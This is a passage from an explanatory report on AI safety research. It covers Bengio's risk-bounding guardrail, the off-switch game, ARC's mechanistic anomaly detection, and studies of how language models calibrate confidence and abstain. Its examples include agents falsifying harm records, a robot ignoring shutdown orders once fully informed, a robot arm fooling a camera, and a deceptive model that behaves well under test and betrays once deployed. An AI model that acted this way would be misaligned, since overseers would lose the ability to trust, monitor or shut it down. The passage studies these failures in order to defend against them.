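Under this bound, the true probability of harm is no higher than the highest probability given by any theory in the plausible set S. A theory belongs to S if its current probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the bound holds for every action at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof works because data generated by the true theory rarely count heavily against it. The chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below δ times its prior probability is at most δ.

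Suppose there are four theories that began with equal probability:

| Theory | Current probability | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 0.5% |
| C | 8% | 20% |
| D | 2% | 90% |

The weighted average chance of harm is 3.6%, so a guardrail that used the average and a 5% limit would allow the action. With α = 0.05, the plausible set contains A, B and C, and the bound is 20%, so the guardrail blocks the action. This bound is guaranteed to hold with a probability of just under 80%. Lowering α to 0.01 raises that probability to almost 96%, but it also adds theory D to the plausible set, which raises the bound to 90%. A stronger guarantee therefore means blocking more actions, many of which may be harmless.

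Bengio and colleagues observed this trade-off in a simulation. An agent chose among ten actions with unknown average rewards, and an "explosion" killed the agent and ended the episode if a reward exceeded a threshold. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. With intermediate values of α, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the average. Even a guardrail that knew the true probabilities allowed many deaths when its limit was 10%, because small risks accumulate. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of dying.

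The guardrail also has to learn about harm from records, which an agent might falsify. The theories "this causes harm" and "this causes harm to be recorded" make identical predictions until the records fail. After that, the evidence favours the second. Bengio and colleagues suggest counting tampering as harm. With a small enough α, both theories are likely to remain plausible until the first failure, so the guardrail could block the first attempt at tampering. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to compute these probabilities at scale, and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimates. The theorem assumes exact estimates, so it does not protect against such exploitation.

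Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build a guardrail of this kind, called Scientist AI. According to *AI Safety* (2026), its core is a predictor that forecasts the consequences of possible actions but pursues no outcomes of its own. If an agent proposes installing a software patch, for example, a separate layer permits it only if the predicted risks are within set limits. The training data also separate what people claim from what is true, so the predictor treats a statement that a product is safe only as evidence.

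*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, published in June 2026, presents the theoretical case for LawZero's Scientist AI. It argues separately that the predictor would be accurate and that it would be safe, and derives a safety bound. The argument for accuracy depends on assumptions about engineering and about the meaning of statements. Support for Scientist AI as a guardrail is still mainly theoretical, and LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026).

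### Uncertainty about the goal

An agent may predict the results of its actions perfectly and still be wrong about which results people want. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked when such uncertainty would lead a robot to let a person switch it off. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait for the person to decide. The action has a value U to the person, which the robot does not know, and switching off has a value of zero. If the person always decides correctly, the advantage of waiting is

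E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

where E means the average over the robot's beliefs. This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

For example, suppose the robot believes the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6, because the person will stop the action if it is bad. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot should wait only if e is below 40%. If the robot becomes 95% sure the action is good, it should wait only if e is below 5%, so greater confidence makes it less willing to defer to a fallible person.

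Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that the robot defers only while it expects to learn something from the person's decision. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference. A robot that has already learned everything it expects people to teach it might still give the action a 60% chance of being good. An order to stop would not change that estimate. Acting would still be worth 2 and stopping zero, so the robot would ignore the order. Uncertainty alone is therefore not enough to ensure that people can switch the robot off.

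Defenders of the approach, including Stuart Russell, one of the game's designers, reply that a robot with a broad enough range of possible goals should stop deferring only once it understands what people want, when deference would matter less. People's wishes also change, which gives the robot more to learn. But this reply holds only if the robot's model of people is sound. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) gives cases in which a programming error in that model removes the robot's reason to obey a shutdown command. Carey argues that obedience should depend on weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified component works correctly.

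### When the truth is not on the list

A falling rate of questions, which counts as success in the mentor theorems, can be a silent failure if the agent's list of possibilities leaves out the truth.

Suppose switches 3 and 6 on the panel of eight are both dangerous. The robot asks about switch 3 and learns that it is dangerous. This eliminates seven of its eight rules, and the remaining rule predicts that every other switch is safe. The robot then presses switch 6 without asking and gets no sign of its error. An answer that contradicted the remaining rule would reveal the problem, but the robot no longer asks questions. It has asked only one of the seven questions it is allowed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that when the true rule is not among those the robot considers, the limit on questions still holds but the predictions may be inaccurate.

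Beliefs based on probability have the same weakness, because no evidence can raise a theory's probability from zero. Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is missing and the data are independent draws from a fixed source, belief settles on the theories closest to the truth. Closeness here means how well a theory predicts the data as a whole, so a theory that misses a rare kind of harm may beat one that is right about the harm but slightly worse on everything else.

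A longer list of theories is more likely to include the true one. Cohen and Hutter suggest a list that covers essentially any world a computer could simulate, but reasoning over it exactly is infeasible. A longer list also leaves less prior probability for each theory. With a million equally probable theories and δ = 5%, the guardrail's α would have to be below 1 in 20 million, so even very improbable theories could block an action.

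The similarity measure that Plaut and colleagues rely on can also be wrong. They give the example of 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumps just above 3 mm, a measure based on a smooth size scale will class the larger spot as familiar when the agent should ask for help.

*Online Learning with Abstention* doesn't assume that the true rule is on the list, and aims to do nearly as well overall as the best available option. This is useful when errors are recoverable, but a good average can include a fatal mistake. Plaut and colleagues' agent already asks occasional random questions in familiar situations to keep learning, and these could reveal that something is missing from the list. But if the robot asks about only one familiar switch in a hundred, it has a 99% chance of pressing switch 6 without asking.

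## The theory of detecting abnormal internal reasons

An agent whose list of possible dangers leaves out the real one gets no warning before it causes harm. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to avoid needing such a list by checking whether the usual explanation for a system's good behaviour still applies. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Mark Xu, who helped develop the approach, described its aim as detecting bad behaviour without knowing exactly what it looks like. The theory is much less developed than the theory of abstention or asking for help. Researchers have proved some results about the mathematical tools such a detector would need, but nobody has proved that the detector would work.

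### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano, who founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), set out the idea in 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. He imagines several cameras pointed at a diamond in a vault, and an AI system that predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. People could use the system to choose a security plan by looking for one for which it predicts footage of the diamond in its place. But a plan that feeds the cameras false pictures would pass this test as easily as one that keeps thieves out. The system may represent the difference internally, since it has to model the vault to predict the footage. Extracting such knowledge from the system is called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

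Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, describes a robot arm that OpenAI tried to train to grasp a ball. The arm instead learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it appeared to grasp the ball. A second camera at a different angle would have exposed this, but a more capable system might learn to fool both.

Christiano's proposal begins with a trusted set of cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is there. The next step is to explain why the system predicts that image, a very specific pattern in which millions of pixels have to agree across several angles and stay consistent over time. Roughly, the explanation might be that the cameras receive light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. For each new plan, the detector checks whether the same explanation accounts for the predicted image.

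Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The image stays the same only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance, so the original explanation fails. It also fails if the thief plays the cameras a recording. Christiano argues that it would fail even if the fake were an atom-for-atom replica. A diamond normally stays the same because small disturbances don't change it, whereas the swap is a huge disturbance engineered to leave no trace. He suggests that if the diamond stays on camera for the normal reason, it may be fair to say that nobody stole it.

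### Measuring how much the normal reasons explain

The formal version uses a function f, which runs the model on an input and returns a number describing some property of its output. In the vault, f(x) could measure how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe under plan x. D is the trusted set, and E[f] is the average of f over D. For a new input x*, the detector has to work out how much of the deviation

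f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the reasons that make f vary on D, and how much comes from new ones.

Suppose f averages 0.70 on the trusted set and varies with the quality of the locks and the number of guards. A new plan scores 0.95, which is 0.25 above the average. If better locks account for 0.23 of this difference, the plan looks good for ordinary reasons. If locks and guards together account for only 0.02, something else produced the other 0.23, and the detector should raise an alarm. The difficulty is calculating these contributions inside a large neural network.

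An unfamiliar input is not necessarily an anomaly in this sense, because a network may process an X-ray from a new scanner exactly as it processes any other. It may also process an ordinary-looking X-ray in an unusual way, which would be an anomaly.

A simpler method would record the network's activations, the numbers its internal units produce, and flag any input that makes them unusual. Neyman argues that this may not be enough, because a basic outlier detector treats all directions of change in the activations as equally important, although some affect the model's behaviour much more than others. He adds that an anomaly may show up only in a complicated combination of activations, such as the product of three that each look normal. ARC therefore hopes to find the features that explain the model's good behaviour and look for unusual values of those features.

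Real behaviour usually has many causes, and a trusted set may contain a few unnoticed bad cases. Christiano (2022) proposes a cautious rule for this situation. The designer chooses a number ε larger than the likely share of bad cases. Any group of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on the trusted set could be the complete list of good reasons, so the detector raises an alarm if even one such group fails to explain the new case. This rule resembles the guardrail of Bengio and colleagues, which acts on the most alarming theory that is still plausible.

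Here is an invented example:

| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of trusted set |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% |
| The lock defeats a thief | 9% |
| A guard dog drives off a thief | 0.6% |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.4% |

With ε at 0.5%, the detector can leave tampering off the list of good reasons but has to keep the dog, so it flags only tampering. At 0.3%, it cannot leave anything out, and tampering passes as normal. At 1%, it can leave out both tampering and the dog, so the dog's next success causes a false alarm. In Christiano's extreme case, a behaviour has a billion equally common causes and ε is one in a billion, so the detector could not distinguish any one of those causes from tampering.

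The rule also requires reasons to be fairly broad. If every case counted as its own reason, the detector could leave out any case and would flag everything.

### Explanations weaker than proofs

A proof would be the ideal explanation, but ARC does not expect to find one for a complex network. It would have to show from the network's weights (the numbers set by training) that a diamond the network predicts at one moment will probably still be there at the next. ARC is instead looking for a heuristic argument, which is weaker than a proof. It is formal reasoning that supports a best guess, and further arguments can revise that guess.

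Mathematicians often presume that two events are independent until someone points out a connection, and then correct for that connection. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) considers how often two numbers that differ by 2 are both prime, for numbers between e¹⁰⁰ and e¹⁰¹. About 1% of numbers in this range are prime, so if the two events were independent, both numbers would be prime about 0.01% of the time. But a prime of this size is odd, so the number two above it is also odd, which doubles that number's chance of being prime and raises the estimate to 0.02%. Allowing for divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate to 0.015%, and allowing for larger divisors changes it further.

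*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical algorithm that takes any mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments π, and outputs G(Y | π), an estimate of Y in light of those arguments. In the paper's example, Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information about the digits, the algorithm estimates each as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, for a total of 90. A calculation showing that the digit for √101 is 5 changes the total to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. With all 20 calculations, the estimate equals the true value, 78. Like a program that checks proofs, the algorithm does not search for arguments, so its estimate is only as sophisticated as the arguments it receives.

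That restriction would let it detect anomalies. Neyman's thesis illustrates this with a small circuit that takes three positive whole numbers, a, b and c, and outputs 1 if max(a, b) = max(b, c). The usual reason for an output of 1 is that b is the largest number, which happens for about a third of inputs. The other reason is that a equals c, which is rare if the numbers can be large. If they range from 1 to 1,000, for example, only about one input in 2,000 produces a 1 solely because a equals c.

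Suppose the algorithm receives only the argument that the circuit outputs 1 whenever b is at least as large as a and c. For the input (3, 9, 5), it estimates an output of 1, which is correct. For (8, 2, 8), the circuit also outputs 1, but the algorithm's estimate is close to 0 because the argument does not cover this case. The gap between the estimate and the output shows that the circuit output 1 for a different reason.

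The same procedure could in principle work for a neural network:

1. Find features that explain why the network earns high reward on the trusted set.
2. Use only those features to estimate its reward on a new input.
3. Raise an alarm if the actual reward is high and the estimate is low.

Neyman gives the example of a financial assistant that earns reward for making a profit, provided its actions pass a check for legal compliance. On the trusted set, it profits from good trades. If it later launders money and hides the evidence, it will still earn a high reward, but the features that explain good trading should not predict that reward.

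Finding the arguments is a serious obstacle, because in general it is as hard as finding proofs. Neyman hopes to learn them alongside the network during training. There is also no satisfactory algorithm for using them yet. Naturally, the algorithm's estimate of how often a circuit outputs 1 should equal the average of its estimates with one input fixed at 0 and at 1, and its estimates should be consistent with any proof it receives about these frequencies. Neyman gives an efficient algorithm that meets both requirements, but it sometimes estimates probabilities below 0 or above 1. He proves that no efficient algorithm can meet both and also keep every estimate between 0 and 1, unless P = PP. That would mean problems as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle could be solved quickly, which most computer scientists doubt.

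Some reasons may also be hard to tell apart, as ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* discusses. One possible case is a simple test for prime numbers. If n is prime, then aⁿ − a is divisible by n for every whole number a, so a program can test n by trying several values of a. However, composite numbers called Carmichael numbers, such as 561, also pass for every a. Knowing that primes pass because they are prime helps a detector tell them from Carmichael numbers only if it has another way to check whether n is prime. Mathematicians have found efficient ways to check this, but there may be no equivalent for distinguishing mechanisms inside a neural network.

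### The case for catching a deceptive model

A deceptive model behaves well on every test it recognises as a test, so a detector that examines only its outputs may find nothing wrong until the model causes harm. Christiano imagines a network that is trained to predict videos but really aims to maximise the number of paperclips. It predicts accurately during training because it concludes that it must do so to survive. Once deployed, it gives false predictions when they would help a robot rebellion.

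The same parts of the network may be active in both situations, but Christiano hopes that different mechanisms explain how the outputs vary. On the trusted set, the predictions change because the network's beliefs about the videos change, while its decision to report those beliefs honestly stays the same. When the network deceives its designers, the predictions depend on what it would be useful to have them believe. The detector's explanation of the honest predictions should then no longer fit, even if nobody had foreseen this form of deception.

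The designers could then shut the system down and retrain it on the case that triggered the alarm. Christiano acknowledges that this might not be enough, because a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic in some settings and people may be unable to judge the flagged case even after examining it. He proposed deliberately planted backdoors as an early test for detectors, and researchers have since run such experiments.

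### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theoretical research from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of it. He argues in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) that such a detector may be unable to separate harmful novelty from harmless novelty. He imagines a thief who sends nanobots into the vault and an AI that defends the diamond with its own nanobots. The diamond stays where it is, but through a mechanism that never occurred in the trusted set. He finds it hard to believe that a detector could class this defence as normal and still class camera tampering as abnormal.

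Matolcsi's former colleagues agree that such false alarms will occur, but expect them only in more outlandish situations. Matolcsi suspects that a thief with a slightly different drill would be enough to cause one. Neither side can settle the matter because there is no working algorithm to test. The answer would determine whether the detector is usable, because harmful anomalies are presumably much rarer than new drills.

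Christiano's 2022 account anticipated the problem and offered several replies. An AI limited to familiar mechanisms might still do much better than people. False alarms may also be tolerable when the purpose is to catch a deceptive model, since people can examine unfamiliar cases more closely. His preferred reply uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. In the trusted set, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond's safety affects both. If a new defence keeps the diamond safe, the sensors still agree for that reason. If a thief fakes both signals, they agree for a different reason. The detector would therefore flag a new reason for the sensors' agreement but not a new reason for the diamond's safety.

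ARC later proposed a related test based on the fragility of tampering. If an AI carries out only half of an honest defence, a thief may take the diamond, but all the cameras will show the same empty vault. Half of a plan to fake the footage may leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault. A detector could use the prediction system to predict what the cameras would show if the AI performed only some of its planned actions, and raise an alarm if they ever disagreed.

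Matolcsi considers this clever and possibly useful, but he has counterexamples. In one, an AI hires people to do the tampering. Carrying out half of this plan would probably produce either a complete fake or no fake, so the cameras would agree and the tampering would go unnoticed. As he understands it, ARC would reply by removing parts of the explanation instead of the plan. The explanation would include separate facts about how the hired people alter each camera, and removing one of these would make the pictures disagree. Matolcsi does not see how to do this in general. An honest defence also depends on background facts, such as the constancy of gravity, and he has no idea whether removing one of them would make the predicted pictures disagree.

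In his other counterexample, a thief tries to tamper with the cameras and an honest AI defends them. Carrying out only half of the defence would leave some cameras working and others showing false images, so the test would flag the honest AI. ARC accepts this weakness and has not proposed a solution. Testing every subset of a plan's actions would also be slow, since a plan with 30 actions has more than a billion subsets. Matolcsi is less worried about this, because an efficient search could probably avoid testing most subsets.

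Matolcsi also doubts that a deceptive model's betrayal would count as abnormal. Such a model always does whatever best serves its long-term pursuit of power, which means behaving well during training and betraying later, so in a sense its reason stays the same. A detector with a broad definition of "the usual reason" would miss the betrayal, while one with a narrow definition would raise many false alarms. The model may also have committed small, unnoticed acts of subversion in training, in which case the trusted set already contains the behaviour the detector is meant to find.

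Christiano answers that the decision to be honest stays fixed on the trusted set and changes at the betrayal, so a detector could use that change to separate normal reasons from abnormal ones. Matolcsi accepts that a suitable dividing line may exist but says he never understood why ARC believes one must. The disagreement depends on how finely the detector distinguishes between reasons, which the theory does not yet specify.

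ARC often tries to avoid this ambiguity by studying a simpler problem, called safe distillation. It assumes a slow, trusted model, T, and a faster model, U, which is trained to give the same answers but might be deceptive. An anomaly is any case where U's answer differs from the one T would give, and the detector has to find these cases in about the time U takes, without running T. This could be possible in principle, because if U can solve the same problems as T, the information needed to predict T's answer should be somewhere inside U.

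Matolcsi argues that nobody knows how to find the explanation for why two systems, U and T, agree. Suppose U is a strong chess network and T is minimax, which works out the consequences of every possible move and takes exponentially long. The two often choose the same move, but he cannot imagine matching the network's activations to parts of that search. He is also pessimistic about more realistic pairs, such as a model that answers immediately and one that reasons at length in words. If the models can use a search engine, the explanation must also include facts about what is on the internet.

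An ARC researcher answered some of these concerns in a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, the opening post of Matolcsi's series. ARC now plans to learn facts about the outside world from data, such as the fact that a calculator gives correct results. It would take these facts as given and explain everything the network computes from them. Matolcsi had worried that deception could go undetected among the facts left unexplained. The researcher replied that the method would favor simple facts, and that "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. The comment addresses search engines and calculators more directly than the problem of matching U to T.

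### From anomalies to estimates

Since 2025, ARC has concentrated on a more concrete goal, which it describes in *Competing with sampling*. Given a network's weights, it wants to estimate the network's average behavior at least as well as someone who runs it on random inputs. Such a method could help measure the risk of rare disasters. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent failures, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to observe one. Someone who knew the failures were independent could estimate each rate separately with about a million runs and multiply the results.

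ARC's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every type of network has an estimator that can estimate the network's average output at least as well as random sampling, if it is given a suitable explanation. Each setting of the weights has its own explanation, which is roughly the same size as the weights. Given the time needed to run the network on 1/ε² random inputs, the estimator should have an average squared error of no more than ε² times the variance of the network's output. If ε is 1%, the estimator should be at least as accurate as averaging 10,000 random runs. For an output that is "yes" about half the time, the typical error would then be at most half a percentage point.

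An explanation could satisfy a careless version of this principle by just stating the answer. ARC therefore requires one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network. A more practical version also requires a way to find the explanation that takes at most a constant factor longer than training the network. ARC plans to find the explanation by watching the training process, partly because the trained network could in theory be impossible to decipher.

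The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not fully defined. Roughly, it must never assume that behaviour it hasn't examined resembles the behaviour it has examined. Suppose a rough argument gives an estimate of 0 for a function's average over 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, but the function outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs the estimator checks. Sampling would put the average at 1, while a mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2¹⁰⁰, which is practically 0, because no argument connects those 100 inputs to the rest. If the function really does always output 1, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, and the estimator would answer 1 once it had that explanation. This requirement matters for a deceptive model because its good behaviour on 100 tests may reveal little about what it will do elsewhere.

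The new approach also changes what a detector would have to report. In a 2026 discussion under *Returning to ARC*, someone asked how an explanation would reveal that a chess program had stopped trying to win. ARC answered that an estimate of the program's chance of winning would be low in the positions where it had decided to play badly, and that the output would never mention "trying". This avoids having to decide whether the program acted for its usual reason, but it requires a precise question about outcomes, which is easier to write for chess than for most of what people want from AI.

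Mechanistic anomaly detection is now an optional part of ARC's plan. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by an ARC researcher, says that nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone produced serious evidence for it. The researcher cannot explain how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, though many colleagues remain optimistic that it is possible. The work is "mostly on the back burner" while ARC studies why models perform well. Outside ARC, one researcher's *MAD Agenda* proposes some concrete conjectures whose proof or refutation would count as progress.

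Estimation has produced firmer results. ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of network more efficiently than sampling does, when performance is averaged over random weights. It has launched a public contest to improve on its methods for such networks. Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure that the estimator has to account for. ARC said in 2026 that it could not yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks.

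Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he writes that ARC's plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a network computes has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding these explanations is not much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before AI overtakes its researchers at about 10%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

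## Measurements of whether language models know when they do not know

Researchers can measure whether a language model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, usually by asking it short factual questions. The results depend on how they measure the model's uncertainty and whether the test rewards expressing it.

### Four ways to read uncertainty

The measure of a model's confidence that takes the least computation is the probability it assigns to its own words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every candidate. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter B serves as the model's confidence in option B. Using these probabilities takes almost no extra computation, although companies don't always reveal them. In free text, however, the probability also depends on how the answer is worded.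 A model that is sure of a date may give 50% to "3 July" and 50% to "July 3", so neither answer looks certain.

Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage works with any chatbot and adds only a few words. But the percentage is itself generated text and may not match how often the model is right. Kalai and colleagues reported that in 2025 most models had a calibration error above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) found that the small open-weight models tested nearly always stated a confidence close to the maximum.

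Researchers can also ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different birthdays for Kalai. Semantic entropy, a method published in 2024, groups answers that mean the same thing, so that a change of wording doesn't count as disagreement, and then calculates −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each group's share of the answers. Ten answers with the same meaning score 0, an even split between two meanings scores 1, and ten different meanings score about 3.3. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, plus the work of comparing meanings. The method misses any error that the model repeats every time, such as a common misconception.

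Finally, the model can check itself. P(True) is measured by showing the model its own answer in a new chat, asking whether it is correct, and reading the probability the model gives to the option that means "yes". P(IK), for "I know", is measured by asking the model whether it knows the answer before it has given one. Each measure takes one extra query. Moon notes that neither is a true probability of being right until someone recalibrates it on questions with known answers.

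That recalibration may not carry over to other questions. Moon fitted P(True) on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which asks about both famous and obscure subjects. The system was supposed to answer only when it had at least a 75% chance of being right. It answered 29% of the questions, and made so many errors that it would have scored better by never answering.

All four readings assume that the model is not trying to hide its errors. A model that gave a false answer on purpose could repeat it in every sample and say it was correct when asked.

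Early results were encouraging. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues found that, with the right prompt, larger models gave better-calibrated estimates of whether they were correct (recounted in *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 as evidence that pretrained models are calibrated. A pretrained model has learned only to predict text and has not yet been trained to be an assistant.

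Preference training, which teaches a model to produce the kind of answer people or other models prefer, can distort the model's confidence. Moon compared versions of four open models before and after this training. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by about 9 percentage points on average, while accuracy barely changed. Temperature scaling removed nearly all of the difference. The models could still rank their answers about as well as before, so the training had mainly made their confidence scores more extreme.

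### Why a calibrated model still invents facts

In their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated after pretraining will unavoidably make some things up. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate the patterns in its training text. If a date usually follows the words "was born on" in that text, a calibrated model will give a date after those words about as often, even for people whose birthdays it has never seen. For each of those people, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

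The proof compares writing with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. The statements to judge are an equal mix of valid ones and random errors. Any language model can do this by accepting a statement if the probability of writing it exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If |V| is the number of valid statements, then

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ.

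The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the training text and the model's own text fall above the cut-off. For birthdays that never appeared in training, the model's judgments are no better than chance, with an error rate of 50%. Doubling this gives nearly 100%, so almost every such date that a calibrated model writes will be wrong.

A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how often the model will meet a fact it has not seen. If a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, and 20 are of species recorded only once, the chance that the next sighting is of a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once is an estimate of how often the model will face an unseen fact. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

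The full theorem subtracts some small corrections. With a billion training examples and perfect calibration, the minimum error rate is 18.9%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a simple learner that nearly reaches this minimum. It memorises every birthday it sees and picks random dates for the rest, and its error rate in this example is at most 20.0%. No learner can do much better, because the training data contain no information about the missing birthdays.

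Models have often invented references even though the titles of books and articles tend to appear many times in training data, so rare facts are not the only cause of such errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a model may represent some kinds of fact poorly. Their extreme case is a 1980s-style model that predicts each word from only the previous two. It can't determine whether "completely out of" should end with "her mind" or "his mind", so across a pair of sentences that need different endings, it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

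A finished chatbot can avoid making things up despite the theorem. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be miscalibrated in the theorem's sense because its replies would no longer resemble the training text. To prevent made-up answers, later training therefore has to break this kind of calibration, but the confidence that the model reports can still be calibrated in the ordinary sense.

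### Tests that reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to abstain, but developers judge the result mainly by benchmarks that count right answers. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and even there "I don't know" might score lower than a fair answer containing factual errors. They illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

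| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it made almost four times as many errors as GPT-5-mini. The researchers then told both models that only correct answers earned credit, so they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini then answered nearly everything and scored 21.8%, against 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini's earlier score was lower because it had abstained, not because it had less knowledge.

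Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in every question, which they call an open rubric. A question might be worth 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.75 for abstaining, so that answering gives a higher expected score only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right. By Chow's rule, the incentive is the same if errors lose 3 points and abstaining scores 0.

They tested the proposal in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered the SimpleQA questions with and without a simple method for reducing errors. The method has the model answer twice, check whether the two answers agree, and abstain if they don't. The table gives average scores per question, first without the method and then with it:

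| Model | No rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The method reduced errors in every model, but a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it based on the first column. When the rule was stated, the method raised every score. The middle column shows a slightly different test, in which the model chose the better of its two answers because abstaining made no sense there.

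The experiment used four stated thresholds, 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The models generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. Without the error-reducing method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right at a penalty of 3, or fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. The models therefore overestimated their chances of being right, or failed to apply the rule to their estimates.

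Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold. A model that follows one in a test may not judge the stakes correctly when nobody mentions them.

### Abstaining without following the rule

A model might abstain more often without applying the threshold at all. Moon tested this on 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They received the scoring rule either alone or with an extra line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain". The average abstention rates were:

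| Stated threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Rule and extra line | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line had a very large effect. Changing the threshold had almost none, and with the rule alone, the models abstained slightly less as the threshold rose. On an average of 13.5% of questions, a model declined to answer at one threshold but answered at a stricter one, which is inconsistent if its confidence stayed the same.

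Moon then told the models how likely their answers were to be right. A model told 80% should answer when the threshold is 50% and abstain when it is 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own answers instead of being given a probability, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention rate by only about 3 percentage points.

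An outside program can make the decision instead by comparing the recalibrated P(True) with the threshold. At thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, this program answered 46%, 17% and 4% of questions, and 71%, 82% and 89% of those answers were right. The models with the extra line answered 7% to 9% of questions at every threshold. The program's advantage was clearest at 50%, where it probably did better because it answered more questions, not because it chose them better. It also benefited from calibration on the same set of questions, and the failure on PopQA shows how much that can matter.

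These results don't transfer directly to the largest models. The four that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold, whereas the largest in Moon's study had 32 billion parameters. But the study shows why a high abstention rate is weak evidence that a model is weighing the stakes. Even the rate itself depends on how a grader treats vague replies. For one model, two ways of counting gave abstention rates of 20% and 1%. (Attempts to train models to follow thresholds belong with the training experiments in the next section.)

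### Questions with no good answer

A model may also need to abstain because the question is faulty. A dog owner might ask how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram, without mentioning the dog's weight. The model can't work out the weight from medical knowledge, so it should ask for it.

AbstentionBench collects more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones, from 20 datasets. The unanswerable questions lack needed information, rest on false premises, concern things nobody knows, or depend on opinion. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of them by deleting the background from maths and science problems and leaving only the final question. They tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and measured how often each abstained when it should have.

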